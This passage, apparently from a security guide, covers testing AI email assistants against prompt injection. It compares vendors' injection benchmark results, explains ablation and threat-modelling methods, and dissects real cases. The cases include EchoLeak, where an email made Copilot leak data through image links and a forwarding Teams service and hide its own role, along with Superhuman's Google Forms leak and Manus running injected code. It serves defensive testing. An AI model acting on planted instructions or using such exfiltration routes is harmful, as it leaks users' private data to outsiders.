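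There is much less evidence about memory attacks than about attacks through tool results. In the last year covered by the survey, the number of papers on memory attacks across sessions rose from three to six. Chu sorted the papers alone, so these counts could be off by one or two. Chu also cites work in which planted records changed an agent's actions on other tasks. None of this evidence gives a success rate for attacks on products that companies can buy today.

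A tester can measure the rate on her own assistant by running at least two sessions. She delivers the hostile email in the first, then opens a new session with the same memory and makes ordinary requests. She repeats both sessions with a harmless email to see which later mistakes the hostile one caused. Reading the stored notes after the first session also helps, because a planted note shows that the first step of the attack worked even if the requests she tried didn't trigger it.

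### Earlier turns of a conversation

Within a session, the model has access to earlier turns only because the surrounding code resends the transcript each time. A hostile user adds to that transcript with every message and also influences the model's replies, which become input on later turns. The user can start with a clearly harmless request and ask for slightly more each time, so that each step is a small extension of something the model has already done and no single message needs to look harmful.

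An attacker who can edit the transcript has more options, such as a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing how it tested the model, that the model was still somewhat vulnerable to these attacks.

Long transcripts also help outside attackers. A hostile email that the assistant opened in the third turn is still in the transcript in the tenth, when the employee may make a request that the attacker can exploit.

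Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes single-turn and multi-turn tests on election integrity. The single-turn test had 300 requests that broke the company's rules. For the multi-turn test, Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios, such as targeting voters by psychological profile, in which a simulated user asked for more with each turn. It ran each scenario ten times with different simulated users and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations per model.

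| Model, without a system prompt | Harmless responses, single turn | Appropriate responses, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.33% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90% |

These models would seem to have almost nothing left to fix if judged by the first column alone. However, the two tests used different requests and somewhat different standards, so the extra turns may not explain the whole gap. Opus 5's 9% is about 11 conversations, and a single scenario that failed in all ten runs would account for nearly all of them. A cleaner experiment would also give the model each conversation's final request on its own and compare the two responses.

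Results for newer models also differ by subject, so an average over all subjects would hide declines in some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports improvement in conversations about biological weapons and a decline in those about surveillance and influence operations. For the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports improvement on surveillance and influence operations but a decline on weapons when the model ran without a system prompt.

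A longer history can also help the defender. In the July 2026 benchmark by Jain and colleagues, defenders that could see earlier rounds lost fewer battles than those that couldn't.

### Current models under indirect injection

The best recent comparison between developers uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI and several developers built. In a new round of the competition, participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as stolen data, deleted files or unwanted payments. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The results below are from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, except the Fable 5 figure, which is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

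| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so safeguards are unlikely to explain Claude's lead. Training might explain part of it, because developers had received attacks from the earlier competition, and a model trained on similar attacks may resist them better than new ones. Anthropic states that it did not train its models on its browser tests, but does not say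 this about the IPI attacks.

The IPI attacks are also a fixed list, so Anthropic runs separate tests in which the attacker can improve. For coding and for computer use, where the agent works with windows and buttons on a screen, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. For browsers, it has 129 environments of its own with attacks by professional testers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

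| Setting and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

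The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic used its "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Opus 5 is clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but how much harder depends on whether one counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In coding without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. These successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, so a persistent attacker succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Successes in the browser were much more concentrated. About 48 of 1,290 attempts worked, all in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

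The coding test is also less adaptive than it sounds, because Anthropic trained the attacker on these same scenarios against earlier models and then used it against Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might well do better.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect. Mythos 5 failed in 11 coding scenarios with probes on and 8 with them off. The probes are very unlikely to have helped the attacker, so chance alone can produce a difference of three scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but by the $3/n$ rule, the true success rate among similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

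A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, but 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against it without safeguards. Sonnet 5 did worse than both on the benchmark but had the lowest attack success rate in the browser, at 0.93%. Thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but seems to have raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

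The available statements about the two newest Claude models are general. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

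### Which figures are comparable

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, have been attributed to the wrong benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues give the same three figures as results for coding environments under Shade, but the figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark for tool use, a fixed set of attacks from the 2025 competition. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports the ART results at one, ten and a hundred attempts and the coding results only at one and 200. With extended thinking, the coding rates were 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Without it, they were 0.7% and 17.5%.

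Anthropic has retired ART, so the series of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% doesn't extend to Opus 5. Its models had scored near the best possible for several releases, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish them. Opus 5's 2.0% on the IPI benchmark comes from different attacks and scenarios, with 15 attempts instead of 100, so it doesn't show that the risk fell from 63% to 2%. Even two ART figures may not be comparable, since Anthropic published one chart for indirect injections alone and another that also counted direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised the success rates.

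The coding test has kept its name and its 200 attempts, but its results don't follow a consistent trend across releases. Opus 4.5 failed in 10.0% of cases. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in none, according to VentureBeat. In the Opus 5 card, however, Opus 4.8 failed in 58% of scenarios and Opus 5 in 33%. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than Opus 5 being three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, since Shade keeps improving between releases.

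In computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 with thinking had a success rate of zero, and Anthropic announced that it would build stronger attacks. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives success rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards on. Both the model and the attacker changed between the two tests, so the published rates don't show how much of the rise came from each.

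Anthropic also changed how it measures attack success in the browser. On its page about prompt injection defenses, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates count only attacks that the model encountered while browsing, and a language model judged whether each one had worked. In the newer test, every attack is certain to reach the model, and a program checks the outcome. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't show that it was four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5.

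Results can be safely compared only between models in the same table of the same card, with the same thinking and safeguard settings. Even then there can be exceptions. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's IPI result isn't comparable with the others, because competition participants had attacked that model directly while writing the attacks.

Comparing developers by their own cards is harder still. A VentureBeat survey of these cards, published after the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026, found that Anthropic reported injection results for four settings and for repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, connectors to outside services. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's score against known attacks isn't comparable to Anthropic's results against attackers who adapt, and the lack of a Google benchmark isn't evidence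 that its models are either more or less resistant to injection.

### What a developer's own test leaves unchecked

A company can't tell from these cards how its own assistant would perform, because the developer tested the model with different tools, instructions and data, and possibly with safeguards the company doesn't have. The 0% browser result applies to Anthropic's own product with auto mode on. The 3.70% result is more relevant to a company that builds an assistant on the bare model.

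Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier separately, since the probes check inputs and the classifier checks outputs. The design is sensible, but the browser table gives only the combined result, so readers can't tell whether an attack that gets past one is also more likely to get past the other. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an automated digest, summarizes an August note by the programmer Simon Willison on an injection that reportedly got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding product 80% of the time. This secondhand summary is weak evidence for the exact rate, but it is still a reason not to assume the browser's 0% applies to other products.

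Anthropic's tests are harsher than real life in one respect. Anthropic points out that its attacker practices on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while real attackers usually have neither advantage. An outsider can still practice on their own copy of a standard product, but sending 200 hostile emails to the same employee would look suspicious.

The tests are incomplete in other respects. Earlier cards included a bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model live, but Anthropic was still setting one up when it published the Opus 5 card. The card's injection results also omit how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the safeguards on and how often the probes flag harmless text. Those rates could determine whether employees using the email assistant leave the safeguards on.

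Anthropic defines prompt injection in that card as a malicious instruction in a tool result and reports no rate for instructions that reach the model through notes saved in an earlier session. A company that lets its assistant keep notes has to measure that rate itself.

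## Testing one design decision at a time

A company can learn from the whole assistant's attack success rate that something is wrong, but not which part to change. Suppose a search attack extracts invoices in 30% of cases. The injection filter may be useless, or the rate might be 90% without it. A tester can find out by treating each design decision, such as a filter, a permission or a confirmation step, as a separate claim and attacking the claims one by one.

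### From a diagram to a list of claims

She starts by drawing how text and data move through the system and marking the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where text from someone with little authority reaches a component that can act with more authority. In the email assistant, strangers' emails, suppliers' documents and outside providers' tool descriptions all cross a trust boundary on their way to the model. Saved notes do too, because they may contain text from any of these.

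The drawing also has to show where data can leave. Sent mail and calendar invitations are obvious exits. The answer on the employee's screen is easier to overlook because she is entitled to read it, but if her browser loads an image that the answer links to, the request for that image can carry data to whoever runs the image's server.

A professional audit can follow a similar plan. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security company used a threat model to guide its attacks on Perplexity's AI browser before launch. The testers found four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. They attribute such flaws to agents failing to treat outside content as untrusted, a mistake that is easier to spot in a diagram with trust boundaries.

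Next the tester writes each decision as a claim that an attack could disprove. For an injection filter, she might write, "No outsider's email can make the assistant send company data, because the filter removes injected instructions before the model reads them." The part after "because" assumes that an attacker can't get instructions past the filter, so she aims her attack at that assumption. "The assistant has an injection filter" can't be tested this way, because it would still be true if her attack succeeded.

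| Design decision | Claim | What the attacker must be unable to do | Attack to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | The model never reads an injected instruction | Word an instruction so that it passes as ordinary mail | Search for text that passes the filter and still works on the model |
| Markers around outside text | The model treats marked text only as information | Write marked text that the model obeys | Run the search with the markers in place |
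| Confirmation before sending | No mail leaves without the employee's consent | Make a harmful message look routine | Mix a few harmful messages into many ordinary ones and see what employees approve |
| List of permitted recipients | Invoices go only to approved partners | Use an approved address or another exit | Test from a partner's account, then try calendar invitations and images |
| Notes saved only at the employee's request | No outsider's text outlives the session | Get his text into something the employee asks to save | Have her save a summary of a hostile email |

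Only the first two attacks need an elaborate search. The confirmation step needs a test with people, and a few trials may be enough to refute the claims about recipients and notes.

### Three older tools

Software engineers had methods for finding such claims long before language models. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The tester goes through the list at every boundary in her drawing. For a stranger's email, spoofing means pretending to be the employee's manager, and elevation of privilege means using the employee's access through the assistant, as an indirect injection does. Repudiation is the most useful entry because confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover it. If the assistant forwards an invoice and the log doesn't show which text led to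 the tool call, the company can't establish whether the employee or an outsider caused it. The tester can't use STRIDE to determine which threats would succeed.

An attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that must all be completed. A set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, while the costs of required steps add up. Suppose an attacker must spend \$300 to find wording that the model obeys, and then either \$5,000 to get data out by mail, \$500 by calendar invitation or \$200 through an image (all invented prices). The cheapest attack costs \$500, and removing the mail tool doesn't change that. Blocking images instead raises the cost to \$800. A tester who measured only how many attacks by mail succeed would wrongly recommend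 removing the mail tool.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers in 1975, and several apply directly to the assistant. Least privilege means that each part has only the access it needs, so a tester can ask whether summarizing one email requires access to the invoice folder. Complete mediation means that every access is checked. A reference monitor, which is code outside the model, does this by checking each action before it takes effect. Fail-safe defaults mean that the assistant refuses when a check crashes or times out, which the tester can verify by making one crash. Open design rules out defenses that work only if the attacker doesn't know about them, such as MELON's hidden prompt. Psychological acceptability applies to the confirmation step, since employees who see fifty confirmation screens a day will probably stop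 reading them.

These principles are good for finding missing protections, but a tester has to attack a filter to learn how well it works.

### Switching a decision on and off

To measure what a filter contributes, the tester compares the attack success rate with the filter on and off, keeping the model version, temperature, tools, cases, judge and number of attempts the same. Some design decisions are hard to switch off without changing something else. Deleting a warning from the system prompt, for example, also shortens the prompt, so the tester may want a third version with harmless text of the same length in its place.

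Holding the attack text fixed as well might seem to make the comparison fairer, but it can produce a badly misleading result. These figures are invented:

| Attack | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 40% | 2% |
| Optimized anew for each configuration | 90% | 85% |

With the fixed list, the filter appears to stop 95% of the attacks that would have worked, but it lowers an adaptive attacker's success rate by only 5 percentage points. The fixed list measures how many existing attacks the filter recognizes. The company needs to know in how many cases an attacker who has noticed the filter can still succeed, so the tester must search for attacks separately in each configuration, with the same budget. *AutoPI* recommends stating the number of attempts behind every such figure. If a filter raises the typical number of attempts from 10 to 500, both configurations may end with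 nearly the same success rate, yet the filter could still help against an outsider who can't practice.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found almost the same pattern in real data when they tested safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B. One safeguard, a likelihood filter, blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability. Adding a single precomputed string to every request succeeded in 32% of cases without the filter and in none with it. A search program that generated fluent prompts for each configuration succeeded in 74% of cases without the filter and 72% with it.

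It is also a mistake to use a stronger attack search against the defended system than against the undefended one. In the invented table, comparing the fixed attack without the filter (40%) to the optimized attack with it (85%) would suggest that the filter helps attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed nearly made this mistake when testing another safeguard, which sends the model several copies of a prompt with random character changes and returns a response from the majority. On Llama 2, their attack succeeded in 15% of cases without the safeguard and 50% with it. But the search against the safeguard had continued from the final prompts of the search without it. When they also ran the prompts from this second search on the model without the safeguard, 42% worked, compared with 53% with the safeguard, so most of the apparent harm came from better prompts.

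The tester can correct for this by trying every successful attack in both configurations and counting a case as broken if any attack works on it. If a filter only blocks text and never changes what the model reads, an attack that works with the filter on should also work with it off, apart from random variation. So a clearly higher success rate with the filter on would mean that the search for attacks with it off wasn't thorough enough.

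She should also use the same cases in both configurations, so that she can see which outcomes changed. On Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 300 pairs of attempts with and without the majority safeguard. In 43 pairs the attack succeeded only without it, and in 15 only with it. If the safeguard had made no difference, each of these 58 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. The drop in attack success from 74% to 65% is therefore unlikely to be chance. The invented drop from 90% to 85% could easily be chance if each configuration were tested on a separate sample of 100 cases.

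### When the model is the variable

The choice of model is also a design decision, but testers can't switch the model off, so they have to replace it with another. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive, isolated-variable method from a study of 14 models. Whether such a comparison is fair depends on what stays fixed and what the attacker may change.

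The tools, system prompt, tasks, permissions, judge and attack budget should be identical for all the models, but testers should search for attacks separately on each one. Jain and colleagues found that attacks developed on one model usually fail on another. If testers developed their attacks on one of 14 models and ran them on the other 13, the first would probably look the weakest for that reason alone.

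A test meant to change only the model may also change the filters around it, because a developer's public service may include filters that a customer can't see or turn off. The result therefore applies to the service, and part of the difference may come from the filters rather than the model.

### EchoLeak: six decisions and their assumptions

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs defeated the protections of Microsoft 365 Copilot one after another. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email from an outsider could make it leak whatever was in its context, without the employee clicking on anything.

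The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related. Copilot then retrieved it along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions: it chose sensitive information and put it into the address of an image. The employee's browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

| Design decision | False assumption | What happened |
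|---|---|---|
| Only employees can use Copilot | Outsiders therefore can't give it input | Anyone could email an employee |
| Copilot combines outside mail with internal files | Outside text won't control what happens to inside data | The email's instructions referred to the internal data |
| A classifier screens for injections | An injection looks as if it addresses an AI | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
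| Copilot removes outside links and images from answers | The remover recognizes every way of writing them | Other valid notations got through |
| The browser loads images only from approved domains | A request to an approved domain goes no further | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain passed requests on to outside servers |
| Copilot names the sources of its answers | The employee will see that the email played a part | The email told the model not to mention it |

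Four of these decisions look like sensible protections, and each would stop a careless attacker. The researchers could work on them separately. Their first version used a link, so the employee had to click. Replacing the link with an image removed the click, but the list of approved domains stopped the image from loading. They then found a SharePoint service that would forward the request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service had no such requirement. Blocking only the Teams service would have left the SharePoint version, which is harder to carry out but still leaks data.

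Two of the false assumptions had little to do with AI, and the company could have tested them without running the model. The program that removes links is ordinary code, so a tester can feed it every notation the format allows and see what remains. She can also check whether any service on each approved domain forwards or stores what it receives. Both checks give the same result each time, unlike a test of the classifier.

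The same mistake about approved domains later affected another email assistant, Superhuman. The security company PromptArmor (not the defense of the same name) found that Superhuman's browser rules permitted images from Google Docs. Willison (2026) explains that Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent to it in a web request, so an attacker could collect emails in their own form. PromptArmor reports extracting partial contents of more than 40 emails in one response. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

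Ravia considers mixing outside instructions with inside data the central failure, and calls it a violation of least privilege. An email from a stranger shouldn't be able to refer to data the stranger has no right to see. Willison (2025) describes the problem more generally as a dangerous combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In an attack tree, these are all required steps, so removing any one would stop the theft. This is a stronger claim than "the classifier detects injections", and a company can check much of it from the diagram.

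Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalized a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports no use by real attackers. Ravia's post ends by promoting Aim Labs' protection against this kind of attack, which would need the same testing as Microsoft's classifier before anyone relied on it.

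### Manus: a warning after the event

The protections in EchoLeak failed to recognize the attack, while in 2026 the agent Manus recognized one too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs connected Manus to Gmail and sent a first email containing a hidden instruction. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and reported it to the user.

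Manus stopped and displayed a warning, which a tester checking only for the warning would have recorded as a success. The researchers examined what Manus had been doing when it stopped and concluded that it had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it. They then tested what would happen if the mechanism didn't detect the danger in time. After trying several encodings, they disguised a harmless piece of JavaScript in an unusual notation. Manus apparently meant only to decode and display the text, but its decoding method also ran the code on a server before the warning appeared.

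The design decision here was to detect malicious instructions and tell the user. It supported two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The user learns about a malicious email.
- Nothing in a malicious email runs.

The first claim held in both tests reported by TechRadar. The second also depended on the detector returning its result before the agent acted, which happened with the plain instruction but not with the disguised code. The tester of the company's assistant should therefore record whether each event happens and when.

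Salt Labs ran only a basic statement, so the experiment shows that an email could get code to run, but not how much damage the code could have done. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program and say the attack no longer works. They concluded that inspecting prompts and model behavior is necessary but not sufficient, and that protection also has to cover what an agent does with its tools.

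### How much a second layer adds

A common response to such failures is to add another layer of defense. Suppose the company has two filters, and each misses 10% of hostile emails. If their failures are independent, both filters miss only 1% of hostile emails. But an email that one filter misses may well be hard for the other to catch, for instance because both were trained on similar examples.

Let $b_1$ be 1 when the first filter misses an email and 0 when it catches it, and define $b_2$ in the same way for the second. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares they miss. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The correlation $\rho$ is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds $p_1p_2$, divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging this definition gives the share that both filters miss:

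$$\Pr(b_1=1,\ b_2=1) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1=p_2=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is $0.01+0.5\times0.09=0.055$, or 5.5%. The second filter still nearly halves the miss rate, but it misses 55% of the hostile emails that get past the first filter, compared with 10% of hostile emails overall.

An attacker who tries emails at random on his own copy would need about 10 tries on average to get past one filter. He would need 100 to get past both if they were independent, and 18 if their correlation were 0.5. But the formula applies only to a fixed collection of emails. An attacker who searches will move toward emails that both filters miss, so a correlation measured on a test set may be far too low for the emails he ends up sending.

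### A study of seven safeguards

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether real safeguards fail together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: the likelihood filter, a simple check for odd-looking tokens, a separate guard model, two probes that read Vicuna's internal states, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the majority safeguard. They tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors, repeating each attack search three times with different random seeds.

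"Fail together" can mean three different things. Two safeguards may be vulnerable on the same *behaviors* when an attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard. They may miss the same *prompt*, which is what the formula requires. Or an attack on the complete stack may succeed, which is what the company cares about. These meanings are not interchangeable. For example, an attacker might be able to beat each of two filters on every behavior without finding a single prompt that gets past both.

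For the behaviors, the correlations between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they appear, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard already had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation for any pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. Accounting for some behaviors being easier to elicit than others reduced the average correlation for the pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

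Noise can also make identical systems appear to differ. The model that judged the responses changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls, even at temperature 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two sets of verdicts on the same responses, using a majority of several calls, and found a correlation of 0.926. So even two safeguards that behaved identically could not have scored much above that. The search added far more noise, and decoding added a little. Without the comparison between undefended runs, a reader might have attributed the 0.6 to the safeguards.

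Correlations for shared prompts can also mislead. The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1 on 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them. Both were also perfectly correlated with the undefended model, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including that model in every comparison of this kind.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked complete stacks, the stacks failed more often than the separate tests had suggested. They had predicted each stack's failure rate by counting the behaviors on which every safeguard in it had failed when tested alone. For six safeguards without the guard model, they predicted 47%, but the attack succeeded on 57% of behaviors. For four pairs, the predictions were 7 to 9 percentage points too low. They attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards.

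Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the pairs. An undefended search succeeds on 74% of behaviors, and two such searches have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on about 67% of behaviors. Treating these two runs as two layers would predict a 7-point benefit from layers that don't exist. A behavior drops out of the prediction whenever one search happens to fail on it, which is more likely with six separate searches. The gaps are good evidence against predicting a stack's strength from separate tests, but weak evidence that the safeguards undermine one another.

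The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger for harmless requests, because no search was involved. Vicuna refused 8% of the 100 harmless requests without any safeguards. 60% were refused by at least one safeguard on its own, so the predicted refusal rate for the seven-layer stack was 60%. The stack refused 83% in all three repetitions, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, which probably explains these new refusals.

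The six-layer stack was also a poor tradeoff. Compared with its best layer alone, it reduced attack success from 65% to 57% of behaviors but raised refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 82%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

Only the guard model seemed to make a large difference, reducing the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different attack, in which a language model reads each response and rewrites its own prompt. It got past the guard model in 19% of cases, using about 24 candidate prompts per behavior, compared with 720 for the original search. The original search could only combine sentences from a fixed pool, and the guard model flagged the results as jailbreaks. A tester should therefore re-optimize with more than one kind of attack, because running a search longer doesn't help if it can't produce the right sort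 of prompt.

Both models in the study are small and old, and the attacks were single-turn jailbreaks, so the percentages don't apply to a current email assistant. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded too rarely to give stable correlations, which were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 in the three comparisons of undefended runs. A company with strong safeguards will have the same problem, because it can't estimate how two filters fail together if they hardly ever fail.

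### Interactions, missed decisions and cost

Testing decisions separately can make two useful protections look worthless. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time with no filter, 20% with either of two filters, and 18% with both (these figures are also invented). Removing either filter alone raises the rate by only 2 percentage points, so the tester might report that neither matters. If the company then removed both, the rate would rise to 90%. The tester can avoid this mistake by testing some decisions in pairs, starting with those that protect the same boundary or do the same job.

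The evaluator also has to look for harm that occurs only when authorized actions are combined. For example, a check on each individual tool call might allow both reading an invoice and sending a message without tracing where the message's contents came from.

A decision that nobody wrote down is harder still to test. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier flaw in Manus, which had a tool for opening parts of its machine to the internet. An injected instruction could make Manus call this tool without anyone's confirmation. The machine also ran a browser-based code editor and stored the editor's password in a local file. Leaving out the confirmation may not have been a conscious decision, so a list of deliberate protections wouldn't have included it.

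Checklists reduce this risk. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts protections by whether they apply to the model, guardrails and system architecture, the harness (the code that runs the model as an agent) or the tools. Chu uses seven layers, which also include memory, cooperation between agents and outside suppliers. The survey presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem is a good reason to check the list for layers without protections, but it is of little use against attacks that cross layers, such as EchoLeak, in which text in an email ended up as a request from a browser.

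The tester can also work backward from the tools. For every tool, and every place where data can leave the system, she asks what stops a stranger from using it through text the system reads. If nothing does, she has found a missed design decision without running an attack.

The remaining obstacle is the number of runs required. Five decisions that can each be on or off give $2^5=32$ configurations. A search with 100 cases and up to 800 attempts per case may need 80,000 runs of the assistant for one configuration, and about 2.6 million for all 32. Testing the complete system and then removing each decision in turn takes six configurations, or up to 480,000 runs. Adding every pair of removals brings the total to 16 configurations and up to 1.28 million runs. Ten decisions would give 1,024 configurations, which hardly any company could test with a serious attack.

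A tester can sensibly start with the checks that need no search, such as feeding every link notation to the link remover or looking for a tool without a confirmation step. The next step is to attack the complete system and see which protections each successful attack got past. This narrows the list of decisions worth switching off, and the tester can focus most attempts on those whose failure would let an outsider send mail, move money or delete files.

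## Rules enforced outside the model

The company can keep the tool that sends mail and have ordinary code decide when the assistant may use it. The model then only proposes actions, so an attacker must find an action that the rules permit or exploit a mistake in the rules.

### Three requirements

A program outside the model that decides which actions to allow is called a reference monitor. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these requirements as a checklist for agent defenses, and a tester can do the same.

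For the first, she lists every way the assistant can affect the outside world and tests whether the monitor detects each one. A check on the mail tool wouldn't detect a browser loading an image, which is how data left Copilot in EchoLeak. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that can run as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools. They acknowledge that in this mode it can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through the proxy.

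The second requirement means that neither an outsider nor the model can change the monitor or its rules. If the assistant can edit files, it shouldn't have write access to the list of permitted recipients. The tester can check this by asking the assistant to add an address.

The third requirement rules out using a language model as the monitor, because nobody can read a model's billions of parameters and confirm that it will always refuse forbidden actions. Code that checks a recipient against a list is only a few lines long, so a person can read all of it. In some designs, code enforces the rules but a model writes them. Narisetty and colleagues note that this makes the third requirement harder to meet.

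### One request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose the employee types, "Find the delivery date in the freight supplier's last email and send it to Anna." The first model, called the privileged model, reads only this request and turns it into a program. In simplified form:

```
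mail = latest_email(sender = "freight supplier")
date = extract("delivery date", mail)
anna = look_up_contact("Anna")
send_email(to = anna, body = date)
```

The interpreter then runs the program. The second line calls the other, quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value for `date`. The privileged model never receives the email, and its program has no line that forwards invoices. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes this as a form of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

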